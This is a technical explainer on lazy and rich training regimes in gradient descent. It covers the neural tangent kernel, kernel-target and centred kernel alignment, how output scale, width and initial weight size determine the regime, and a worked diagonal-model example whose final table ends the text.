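# Lazy and rich training in gradient descent, and what neural tangent kernel alignment shows about them

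## The tangent kernel and how two kernels are compared

Lazy training and rich training are two ways a neural network can fit its data under gradient descent. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, and gradient descent changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples fastest. In lazy training, the parameters move so little that the network behaves throughout training like a linear model built on the features given by its random starting weights. In rich training, which many papers call feature learning, the features themselves change. Both can reduce the training error to zero, but they generally produce different functions, which give different answers on new data.

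Scale largely decides whether training is lazy or rich. In *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, Karkada (2024) derives a single "richness" setting for wide networks that ranges from one to the other. Theory covers the lazy end well, but practical networks often train far from it (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, 2026). It would therefore be useful to tell where a given training run falls, and many attempts to do so use the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A kernel is a table of similarities between pairs of inputs. In the NTK, the entry for two inputs measures how much a small training step on one shifts the network's output on the other.

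### From gradient descent to a kernel

Write $f(w,x)$ for the output of a network with parameters $w$ on input $x$, and suppose for simplicity that the output is a single number. There are $n$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with targets $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The squared loss is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(w,x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

Theorists usually study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The parameters then follow the negative gradient of the loss in continuous time:

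$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(w,x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_w f(w,x_i).$$

So each training example pulls the parameters along its own gradient, in proportion to its current error. What does that do to the output at some input $x$, which may or may not be in the training set? By the chain rule the output changes at the rate $\nabla_w f(w,x)\cdot dw/dt$, and substituting the line above gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}f(w,x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(x,x_i)\,\big(f(w,x_i)-y_i\big),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w,x').$$

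The function $K$ is the NTK. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it and gave it its name. Now collect the outputs on the training inputs into a vector $f$, the targets into a vector $y$, and the kernel values $K(x_i,x_j)$ into an $n\times n$ matrix, also written $K$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-K\,(f-y).$$

(Some papers average over examples instead of summing, or carry a learning rate in front. Both only change the units of time.)

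The equation is exact for a network of any width and depth under gradient flow, at every moment of training. The difficulty is that $K$ depends on $w$, so it generally changes during training. Researchers call the kernel of an actual network at a given step the "empirical" NTK, to distinguish it from the idealised kernel of an infinitely wide network.

### What follows if the kernel stays fixed

Suppose $K$ did not change. The error vector $r=f-y$ would then obey $dr/dt=-Kr$, whose solution is $r(t)=e^{-Kt}r(0)$. The matrix $K$ is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n\ge 0$. Each eigenvector is a pattern of outputs across the training set. The part of the error that lies along $v_i$ shrinks on its own, without reference to the others:

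$$v_i\cdot r(t)=e^{-\lambda_i t}\;v_i\cdot r(0).$$

Patterns with large eigenvalues come quickly and patterns with small ones slowly. The gaps can be wide. For a batch of 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, Jacot and colleagues computed the top three eigenvalues of the NTK of a network 10,000 units wide and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Error along the first pattern therefore decays about 42 times as fast as error along the second. (The first pattern was nearly constant across the digits, so what such a network learns first is roughly the average target. That constant pattern will matter again below.)

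Outputs away from the training set follow from the same equation. Let $k(x)$ be the vector of kernel values between a new input $x$ and the $n$ training inputs, and let $f_0$ be the network's function before training. If $K$ is invertible, adding up all the changes from the start to infinite time gives

$$f_\infty(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}y+\Big(f_0(x)-k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}f_0\Big).$$

The first term is kernel regression, a standard method much older than the NTK. It predicts the value at a new point as a weighted sum of that point's similarities to the training points, with the weights chosen to reproduce the training targets exactly. The bracketed term comes from the random initialization. It is zero on the training points and adds some noise elsewhere. Multiplying the kernel by a constant speeds up the learning of every pattern equally but does not change $f_\infty$, because the constant cancels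 between $k(x)$ and $K^{-1}$.

A kernel is exactly constant when the output is linear in the parameters. One can force this by replacing the network with its first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights $w_0$,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(w,x)=f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0),$$

which is the linearised model. It is linear in $w$ only; as a function of the input it can be as crooked as the original network. Every training step adds some combination of the same $n$ gradient vectors, so the parameters never leave the flat sheet through $w_0$ that those vectors span. Of all the parameter settings that fit the data, gradient flow on this model reaches the one closest to $w_0$, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) explain in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*. Lazy training is the case in which a real network stays near its linearised model while the loss falls.

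Jacot and colleagues proved that a fully connected network trains with a fixed tangent kernel in the limit where the widths of its hidden layers go to infinity. They drew all parameters from a standard normal distribution and divided the input to each layer by the square root of the previous layer's width. Their first theorem states that the kernel at the start of training, which is random in any finite network, converges in this limit to a deterministic one that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. Their second theorem states that the kernel then stays constant over any fixed length of training, under mild conditions that the squared loss meets. The infinitely wide network therefore does kernel regression with a kernel that can be computed without the data.

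They also tested the kernel at finite width, using four-layer networks of width 500 and 10,000 with ten random starts each. They plotted the kernel before training and again after 200 steps. At width 10,000 it hardly changed, but at width 500 it "inflated", or grew in overall size. In a separate test, they were surprised to find that the narrower networks converged faster than the wide ones. They suggested inflation as the reason, because doubling the kernel's size has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. A kernel can therefore grow substantially without changing what the network would eventually predict, which is one reason to compare kernels by direction alone.

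### The full kernel and the feature kernel

The NTK sums over all the parameters. It helps to separate out the last layer. Most networks end in a linear readout, $f(w,x)=a\cdot\varphi(x)$, where $\varphi(x)$ is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and $a$ the final weights. The gradient with respect to $a$ is just $\varphi(x)$, so

$$K(x,x')=\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')+\big(\text{the contribution of all lower layers}\big).$$

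The first term is the feature kernel, also called the last-layer NTK or the conjugate kernel. It is the NTK the network would have if everything below the readout were frozen. It takes much less computation than the full NTK because it needs only the activations and no gradients.

The smallest example shows how the two kernels can differ. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, study a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, $f(x)=a^{\top}Wx$, whose NTK is

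$$K(x,x')=x^{\top}W^{\top}W\,x'+\lVert a\rVert^2\,x^{\top}x'.$$

The feature kernel is the first term. Training can stretch it along input directions that matter for the task. The second term comes from training $W$ and is the inner product of the inputs times a scalar, so training can rescale it but cannot stretch it along particular directions. Reorganising the features here changes both kernels, but the full NTK also includes the second term, which has no information about the task. In nonlinear networks, the lower layers' term can also change shape, and measuring only the feature kernel then misses part of the change.

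Lazy training differs from training only the last layer. In the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, the change in any single hidden activation shrinks to zero, but the lower layers' contribution to the kernel does not, because the many tiny changes add up in the output.

### The angle between two kernels

To ask whether a kernel has changed, or whether it suits a task, one needs a number for how similar two kernel matrices are. The usual choice predates the NTK by well over a decade. In 2001 Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed treating each $n\times n$ matrix as one long list of $n^2$ numbers and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

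$$A(K,K')=\frac{\langle K,K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert K'\rVert_F},\qquad \langle K,K'\rangle=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij},\qquad \lVert K\rVert_F=\sqrt{\langle K,K\rangle}.$$

For kernel matrices this cosine lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when one matrix is a multiple of the other, so scaling up a kernel does not change the cosine.

Their interest was in choosing a kernel for a classifier before training it. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, they argued, the ideal kernel would be $yy^{\top}$, whose entries are $+1$ for two inputs of the same class and $-1$ for two of different classes. Putting $K'=yy^{\top}$ into the cosine gives

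$$A(K,yy^{\top})=\frac{y^{\top}Ky}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert y\rVert^2}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot y)^2}{\lVert y\rVert^2\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}} .$$

The right-hand form shows that the ratio is high when the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which are the patterns a fixed kernel learns fast. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate $(f-y)^{\top}K(f-y)$. For a network whose outputs start at zero, this rate is initially $y^{\top}Ky$, the numerator of the ratio, so its alignment at the start of training is the initial speed of learning per unit of kernel size and label size.

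Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, objected that this cosine needs one more step. Any kernel is an inner product of feature vectors, and those vectors usually have a non-zero mean that all inputs share. The shared part does nothing to tell inputs apart, but it adds a constant to every entry of the matrix and can dominate the cosine. Their remedy is to subtract the mean feature vector first. On the matrix this amounts to

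$$K_c=HKH,\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. In words: take away from each entry its row mean and its column mean, then add back the mean of the whole table. The cosine of two matrices treated in this way is centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\text{CKA}(K,K')=\frac{\langle K_c,K'_c\rangle}{\lVert K_c\rVert_F\,\lVert K'_c\rVert_F}.$$

They give an example that can be worked by hand. A fraction $q$ of the points sits at $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, the rest sit at $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and the kernel is $x\cdot x'+1$. The kernel equals 2 for points of the same class and 0 otherwise, so it separates the classes perfectly. CKA with the labels is 1 for every mixture of the two classes. The uncentred cosine is $\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$, which is about 0.71 when the classes are equal in size and about 0.91 when one class makes up a tenth of the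 data, though the kernel is no better in the second case. On real data, centring sometimes made little difference. Across a range of kernels on the Spambase dataset, both versions correlated with accuracy at about 0.99. Centring made a large difference on one dataset, Splice, where the centred version correlated at 0.95 and the uncentred one at −0.45.

Uncentred alignment is too low even when the labels are balanced. If the labels sum to zero, $yy^{\top}$ is already centred and the centred and uncentred alignments have the same numerator, but the uncentred version still divides by the norm of the whole kernel, including its constant part. This matters for an NTK because the leading eigenvector on MNIST was close to constant and had an eigenvalue 42 times the next.

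Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) brought CKA into wide use in deep learning with *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They applied it to hidden-layer activations to match layers between networks trained from different random starts. Neither matrix in their comparison involves labels. They wanted a measure that ignores rotations of the activations and changes in their overall size, which they got by comparing inner products between examples. They rejected measures that ignore every invertible linear transformation, because these give the same score to all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as examples. They also expressed CKA in terms of the squared overlaps between the two kernels' eigenvectors, each weighted by the product of the corresponding eigenvalues. Rearranging eigenvectors with small eigenvalues therefore barely changes the score,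 and the same is true of the uncentred cosine.

### Two quantities called "NTK alignment"

Papers on lazy and rich training use the cosine in two ways, and often under the same name.

Kernel alignment can be used to compare the current kernel with the kernel at the start of training, $A(K_t,K_0)$. *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) calls this "tangent kernel alignment" and calls the same comparison for the feature kernel "representation alignment". $A(K_t,K_0)$ starts at 1 by definition, and training looks lazy if it stays there and rich if it drops. Some papers report a distance that rises as the alignment falls, such as the "kernel distance from initialization" in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024).

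The other use compares the kernel with the labels, through $y^{\top}Ky/(\lVert K\rVert_F\lVert y\rVert^2)$, and here a rise during training indicates richness. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) and *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) call this "NTK alignment", while *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) calls it kernel-target alignment. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) uses "label-NTK alignment" in a related but looser sense, to describe how the label vector spreads over the kernel's eigenvectors, with little of it on those with small eigenvalues.

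So "high NTK alignment" late in training can mean that the kernel has not moved, or that it fits the task. These are separate facts. Take 100 training inputs and a starting kernel equal to the identity matrix, so that each input resembles only itself, and alter it in three ways:

| Change to the kernel | Alignment with the initial kernel | Alignment with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 |
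| Every eigenvalue multiplied by 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Eigenvalue along the labels raised from 1 to 10 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Eigenvalue along a direction perpendicular to the labels raised from 1 to 10 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The last two kernels are equally far from the starting kernel, but only one has become more aligned with the labels. The starting label alignment of 0.10 depends only on the number of inputs, because an identity kernel's label alignment is one over the square root of that number. With 1,000 inputs it would be 0.03.

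Two papers that mean the same quantity may still compute it on different kernels or inputs. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) use "NTK alignment" as shorthand for the alignment between the labels and the feature kernel, not the full NTK. They evaluate it separately on training and test inputs. Kumar and colleagues use the full NTK at the start of training and evaluate it on the test set. The choice of inputs can change the result, as the first experiments with the measure showed. Cristianini and colleagues reweighted the eigenvectors of a kernel on breast cancer data to raise its alignment with the known labels. When half the labels were known, alignment on the held-out half also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18. When a fifth were known, alignment rose from 0.07 to 0.27 on the known labels but fell from 0.08 to 0.03 on the rest.

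A measure called CKA may not include centring. Kumar and colleagues call their ratio centred kernel alignment and cite both Cortes and Kornblith for it, but their printed formula, $y^{\top}K_0y/(\lVert K\rVert_F\lVert y\rVert^2)$, has no centring step. Atanasov and colleagues give the same ratio and call it alignment. In the main example of Kumar and colleagues, the target is half the square of a linear function of the input, so it is never negative. Unless they removed the mean of the labels beforehand, part of their ratio reflects the weight the kernel gives to a constant function.

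## What makes training lazy or rich

Researchers largely agree about what makes training rich, though they disagree about how to measure richness. A network trains lazily if it can fit its data before its gradients have changed much. This depends on the scale of its output, the size of its starting weights, its width and the balance between its layers.

### Output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, introduced the term "lazy training" and found a condition for it by comparing two effects of a single gradient step. Let $f(w)$ be the vector of outputs on the training inputs, $Df$ the matrix of its first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $D^2f$ the second derivatives. The rows of $Df$ are the gradients whose inner products make up the NTK. A small step of size $\eta$ lowers the loss $L$ by one fraction and changes the gradients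 by another:

$$\frac{|\Delta L|}{L}\approx\eta\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2}{L},\qquad \frac{\lVert\Delta (Df)\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert}\lesssim\eta\,\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert\,\lVert D^2f\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert}.$$

Training is lazy when the loss falls much faster than the gradients change, which is guaranteed if

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert}{L}\gg\frac{\lVert D^2f\rVert}{\lVert Df\rVert}.$$

For the squared loss, $L=\tfrac12\lVert f-y\rVert^2$ and $\lVert\nabla L\rVert$ is roughly $\lVert Df\rVert\,\lVert f-y\rVert$. Substituting these, and ignoring a factor of 2, turns the condition into

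$$\kappa=\lVert f(w_0)-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(w_0)\rVert^2}\ll 1 .$$

One can read $\kappa$ as the ratio of two distances. The first is how far the parameters must move to remove the error, roughly $\lVert f-y\rVert/\lVert Df\rVert$. The second is how far they can move before the gradients change substantially, roughly $\lVert Df\rVert/\lVert D^2f\rVert$. If the first is much smaller than the second, the gradients stay nearly the same throughout training. A small $\kappa$ is therefore sufficient for lazy training, but Chizat and colleagues note that training can also be lazy when $\kappa$ is large.

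Now multiply the output by a constant $\alpha$. The first and second derivatives both grow by a factor of $\alpha$, but the first derivative enters $\kappa$ squared, so

$$\kappa_{\alpha f}=\frac1\alpha\,\lVert\alpha f(w_0)-y\rVert\,\frac{\lVert D^2f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert Df(w_0)\rVert^2}.$$

If the network's output starts at zero, the initial error is $\lVert y\rVert$, and the rescaling divides $\kappa$ by exactly $\alpha$. Otherwise, the initial error grows with $\alpha$ and cancels the reduction in $\kappa$. To make the output start at zero, experimenters usually subtract the network's initial function from its output, or pair each hidden unit with a copy of opposite sign.

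This argument covers one step. For the whole of training, Chizat and colleagues proved bounds for gradient flow, with the loss divided by $\alpha^2$ so that the time needed to fit the data does not depend on $\alpha$. Write $w_\alpha(t)$ for the parameters of the network and $\bar w_\alpha(t)$ for those of its linearised model. If the output starts at zero, then over any fixed length of training

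$$\lVert w_\alpha(t)-w_0\rVert=O(1/\alpha),\qquad \lVert w_\alpha(t)-\bar w_\alpha(t)\rVert=O(1/\alpha^2),$$

$$\lVert\alpha f(w_\alpha(t))-\alpha f_{\text{lin}}(\bar w_\alpha(t))\rVert=O(1/\alpha).$$

When $\alpha$ is ten times as large, the parameters move about a tenth as far and deviate from the linearised path by about a hundredth as much. The factor multiplying the output is also ten times as large, so the difference between the network's function and its linearised version shrinks to about a tenth.

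For the squared loss they also gave an explicit bound. After a training time equivalent to $k$ gradient steps, the gap between the two outputs, as a fraction of the initial error, is at most $k^2$ times $\kappa_{\alpha f}$ (with the derivatives replaced by their worst-case values near the start). The bound is weak for long runs because of the factor $k^2$. A separate theorem removes the dependence on time if the loss is strongly convex and the network has enough parameters to fit any set of labels. With too few parameters, a network with large $\alpha$ still converges quickly, but to a local minimum that may not be the best one.

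Any smooth model whose output is zero at initialization becomes lazy when $\alpha$ is large enough, including narrow neural networks and models that aren't neural networks.

Changing the size of the starting weights often has the same effect. In a network of $q$ layers with rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^q$. Starting with weights $s$ times as large is therefore equivalent to setting $\alpha=s^q$.

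*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which the same network trains either lazily or richly, depending on $\alpha$. A two-layer "student" network with 200 ReLUs learns to imitate a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With $\alpha=0.1$, the student's weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three units. With $\alpha=30$, the loss also drops, but the weights barely move and show no sign of the teacher's directions.

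### Width

Because the proof of a fixed kernel by Jacot and colleagues applied to infinitely wide networks, laziness at first looked like a property of size. It turned out to depend on the factor in front of the last layer. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x)=c_m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where the starting weights are random and of order 1. For networks of this kind, with a smooth nonlinearity $\phi$, Chizat and colleagues showed that the expected value of $\kappa$ is at most of order

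$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,c_m}.$$

With $c_m=1/\sqrt m$, as in the setting of Jacot and colleagues, both terms shrink as the network widens, so training becomes lazy, but with $c_m=1/m$ the second term stays at 1 at any width.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) calculates how much one training step changes the hidden units and the output in each case. With the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the gradient for a single hidden unit is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so one step moves the unit by that much. The output then changes by the number of units times the output factor times the movement of each unit, which is $m\times 1/\sqrt m\times 1/\sqrt m=1$. The contributions add up instead of cancelling because every unit has moved along its own gradient. With the factor $1/m$, the gradient for each unit is of order $1/m$, and the learning rate has to grow in proportion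 to $m$ for the output to move at a useful speed. Each unit then moves by $m\times 1/m=1$, and the output changes by $m\times 1/m\times 1=1$. The output learns equally fast with both factors, but the movement of each hidden unit shrinks toward zero as $m$ grows with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, and does not with $1/m$.

The limit with $c_m=1/m$ is called the mean-field limit. The output is an average over units, so a very wide network can be described by the distribution of its units, which evolves according to a partial differential equation. The choice of $c_m$ also determines the size of the starting output. A sum of $m$ random terms has size of order $\sqrt m$, so the starting output is of order 1 with the factor $1/\sqrt m$ and goes to zero with the factor $1/m$.

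Yang and Hu extended this to networks of any depth. They considered every way of scaling the weights, the starting variances and the learning rate with powers of the width $m$, and discarded the choices for which training blows up or the function never changes. The remaining choices fall into two groups, according to how much the last hidden layer's activations change during training, an amount of order $m^{-\rho}$. If $\rho=0$, the network learns features in the infinite-width limit, and its feature kernel changes. If $\rho>0$, the infinitely wide network follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel. No choice gives both, and none gives an intermediate theory, such as a linearised model with a few higher-order corrections. They also proved that any limit that learns features must start with an output of exactly zero.

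Their proof assumes a particular kind of nonlinearity, and they give a counterexample without it. If a two-layer network has no nonlinearity and only its first layer trains, the output is linear in the trained weights, so the NTK is constant, but the hidden activations can still change by order 1. A fixed tangent kernel can therefore coexist with changing features, although the theorem rules this out for standard nonlinear networks at infinite width.

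Of the choices that learn features, Yang and Hu singled out the one in which every layer changes as much as it can without instability, and named it the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. The output weights start with size of order $1/m$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt m$, the hidden weight matrices keep their usual size, and suitable learning rates keep every layer's contribution from vanishing. With one hidden layer, µP is the mean-field limit in another notation. The default settings of common software, by contrast, lead to a fixed kernel at infinite width, because the learning rate must shrink as $1/m$ to prevent a blow-up. The theorem concerns the limit, and Yang and Hu stress that a network of finite width with default settings can still learn features.

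At finite width there is a continuum, and the richness setting of Karkada places a network on it. Let $\lVert\Delta h\rVert$ be the length of the change in a hidden layer's activation vector in one step, and let it scale as $m^r$. The exponent $r$ runs from 0 at the NTK end to $\tfrac12$ at the µP end. The first-order term in the Taylor expansion of the output always has order 1, but the second-order term has order

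$$\frac{\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2}{m}=m^{2r-1}.$$

The error of the linearised model therefore shrinks as $1/m$ at $r=0$ and as $1/\sqrt m$ at $r=\tfrac14$, and does not shrink at $r=\tfrac12$. With any exponent below $\tfrac12$, a network becomes lazy as its width grows, but a network of practical width may be far from that limit. Karkada also finds that a convolutional network with default settings is stable at moderate widths, and suggests that such networks may behave much like µP networks in practice.

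### Where the boundary lies

Output scale and width can be combined in a single quantity. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) trained networks with the predictor $\alpha\,(f(w,x)-f(w_0,x))$, where $f$ includes the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in its last layer. A constant $\alpha$ then gives the NTK scaling, and $\alpha = 1/\sqrt m$ gives the mean-field scaling. In their main experiments, they trained networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images to sort clothing into two groups. They varied $\alpha$ over 11 orders of magnitude.

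For each width, the test error went from one level to another as $\alpha$ grew, but the change came at a different $\alpha$ each time. When they plotted the error against $\sqrt m\,\alpha$ instead, after shifting and stretching each curve vertically, the curves for different widths fell on top of one another. The boundary between the regimes therefore lies at

$$\alpha^*\sim\frac{1}{\sqrt m},$$

and their measurements of the kernel's movement scale with the same quantity. Once $\sqrt m\,\alpha$ reached about 1,000, the test error matched that of a network whose kernel they had frozen at its starting value.

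A network 10,000 units wide thus needs an $\alpha$ ten times smaller than one 100 units wide to be equally far from the boundary. Someone who widens a network without adjusting $\alpha$ also makes it lazier, so they cannot attribute the result to width alone. Later work often includes this adjustment. For example, *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses an output scale of $\alpha=1/(\gamma_0\sqrt m)$ and varies $\gamma_0$ from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich).

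Although width and output rescaling share a common boundary, Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* that they make $\kappa$ small for different reasons. Rescaling shrinks the first factor, the initial error relative to the output scale. If the output starts at zero, rescaling amounts to training the original network on the labels $y/\alpha$, which are nearly zero. Increasing the width shrinks the second factor, $\lVert D^2f\rVert/\lVert Df\rVert^2$, without changing the labels or the error.

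A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, a single input $x$ and fixed output weights $a_i=\pm1$ shows how width reduces curvature relative to the gradient. Each hidden weight $w_i$ affects only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives of the output is diagonal. With the output scaled by $1/\sqrt m$, the diagonal entries are $a_i\phi''(w_ix)\,x^2/\sqrt m$. The norm of the matrix is the largest of these in absolute value, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of $m$ terms of order $1/m$, so it is of order 1. Widening the network therefore spreads a gradient of roughly constant length over more parameters, while the curvature in every direction goes to zero.

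Lazy training is commonly described as training in which the parameters hardly move. This describes the effect of a large $\alpha$ well, but for wide networks it depends on how one measures distance, as follows from the work of Liu and colleagues. Each of the $m$ weights moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but the squared distance from the start is about $m\times 1/m=1$, which does not vanish as the width grows. The distance cannot vanish because the parameters must move at least as far as the initial error divided by the largest gradient.

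In some architectures, increasing the width also doesn't make the kernel constant. Liu and colleagues proved that if a wide network applies a nonlinear function to its final output, the second derivatives generally stay as large as the gradient, and the kernel changes during training even though each weight moves very little. A narrow "bottleneck" layer in the middle of a wide network generally has the same effect.

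Depth raises a similar question for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to a running signal. To keep the signal from exploding in a network of $L$ layers, one multiplies each correction by a small factor $L^{-p}$. *MuCon* (2026) gives an argument for why the exponent matters when each correction is a product of two weight matrices. Suppose each matrix changes by an amount of order $L^{p-1}$ in training, so that the effects of all $L$ layers add up to order 1. Changing one matrix at a time alters a layer's correction by $L^{-p}\times L^{p-1}=L^{-1}$, and the joint effect of changing both is of order $L^{-p}\times L^{2(p-1)}=L^{p-2}$. The joint effect is smaller by a factor of $L^{p-1}$, which vanishes as $L$ grows if $p<1$ but stays at order 1 if $p=1$. Each layer of a very deep network therefore becomes linear in its own weights with a factor of $1/\sqrt L$, but not with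 $1/L$.

According to *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026), experiments have not yet shown conclusively whether a factor of $1/L$ or $1/\sqrt L$ works better. Simon and colleagues also leave open which limit matters more.

### From the l2 norm to the l1 norm

The results so far tell when a network follows its linearised model, but not what it does otherwise. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, answered this exactly for a model simple enough to solve. Its output is linear in the input, but each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

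$$f(w,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\beta_i x_i,\qquad \beta_i=u_i^2-v_i^2 .$$

All the weights start at the same value $s$, so every coefficient starts at zero. The model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network in which each hidden unit connects to a single input. Its NTK is

$$K(x,x')=4\sum_{i=1}^{d}(u_i^2+v_i^2)\,x_ix'_i,$$

which at the start is $8s^2\,x\cdot x'$.

The solution follows from the way each pair of weights moves. Gradient flow multiplies $u_i$ and $v_i$ by opposite factors, so that $u_i=s\,e^{z_i/2}$ and $v_i=s\,e^{-z_i/2}$ for some number $z_i$ that builds up during training. The product $u_iv_i$ therefore keeps its starting value $s^2$. The coefficient is

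$$\beta_i=s^2(e^{z_i}-e^{-z_i})=2s^2\sinh z_i,$$

and the vector of the $z_i$ is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. These facts determine where training ends. Among all the coefficient vectors that fit the data, gradient flow selects the one that minimises

$$Q_s(\beta)=s^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{s^2}\right),\qquad q(z)=2-\sqrt{4+z^2}+z\,\text{arcsinh}(z/2).$$

For small arguments $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so when $s$ is large the model learns the solution with the smallest l2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which is the kernel regression solution. For large arguments $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$, so as $s$ goes to zero the model instead learns the solution with the smallest l1 norm (the sum of absolute values). This favours sparse solutions, with most coefficients at zero, a bias that no kernel method has.

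A single training example shows the difference. If the input is $(1,\tfrac12)$ and the label is 1, any coefficients with $\beta_1+\tfrac12\beta_2=1$ fit perfectly. Of these, $(0.8,0.4)$ has the smallest l2 norm and $(1,0)$ has the smallest l1 norm. Solving the equations above gives $(0.80,0.40)$ for $s=3$, $(0.80,0.39)$ for $s=1$, $(0.95,0.10)$ for $s=0.1$ and $(0.995,0.01)$ for $s=0.01$.

A moderately small $s$ is enough here because the first input coordinate is clearly more useful. If the input is $(1,0.9)$ instead, the l1 solution is still $(1,0)$, but for small $s$ the unwanted second coefficient is roughly $s^{0.2}$. Reducing it to 0.01 requires an $s$ of about $10^{-10}$. This exponent becomes more negative as the two coordinates get closer to equal, which is why the rich limit may require exponentially small weights.

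Woodworth and colleagues proved general versions of this. An $s$ that is only polynomially large is enough to come close to the l2 solution. For the l1 solution, their guarantee needs an exponentially small $s$, and they showed that for some problems $s$ cannot be much larger. A network can therefore be well outside the lazy regime and still be far from the rich limit. Very small weights also make training slow, because the gradient vanishes at the saddle point where all weights are zero. If the squares become cubes or higher powers, as in a network of three or more layers, a polynomially small $s$ is enough for the l1 solution.

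The benefit of small weights depends on the task. The l1 norm suits tasks where only $k$ of the $d$ true coefficients are non-zero. To generalise well on such a task, the l1 solution needs on the order of $k\log d$ examples, while the l2 solution needs on the order of $d$.

Woodworth and colleagues also used a wider model, a product of two matrices with inner dimension $m$, to connect weight size with width. Each entry of the product is a sum of $m$ terms with random signs, which largely cancel. The sums of squared weights, which set the size of the kernel, do not cancel, so they are larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$. The regime depends on $\sigma\sqrt m$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the product at the start. A wide model can therefore start with an output close to zero and still be lazy.

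### A worked example with two inputs

The same diagonal model shows how the two kinds of alignment from the previous section behave in a lazy run and a rich run. The inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with labels 1 and 0, and all four weights start at $s$. The kernel matrix is then diagonal, with diagonal entries $4(u_i^2+v_i^2)$, so it starts as $8s^2$ times the identity.

The model already predicts 0 for the second input, so there is no error and its weights never move. Its kernel entry stays at $8s^2$. For the first input, training must reach $u_1^2-v_1^2=1$, while the product $u_1v_1$ stays at $s^2$. Since

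$$(u_1^2+v_1^2)^2=(u_1^2-v_1^2)^2+4u_1^2v_1^2=1+4s^4,$$

the final kernel is

$$K_\infty=\begin{pmatrix}4\sqrt{1+4s^4}&0\\0&8s^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives the alignments, without centring, for four starting scales. Relative change means $\lVert K_\infty-K_0\rVert_F/\lVert K_0\rVert_F$.

| Starting scale $s$ | Alignment with the labels, start | Alignment with the labels, end | Alignment with the initial kernel, end | Relative change of the kernel |
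|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.707 | 0.708 | 1.000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.745 | 0.998 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.9998 | 0.72 | about 35-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.707 | about 3,500-fold |

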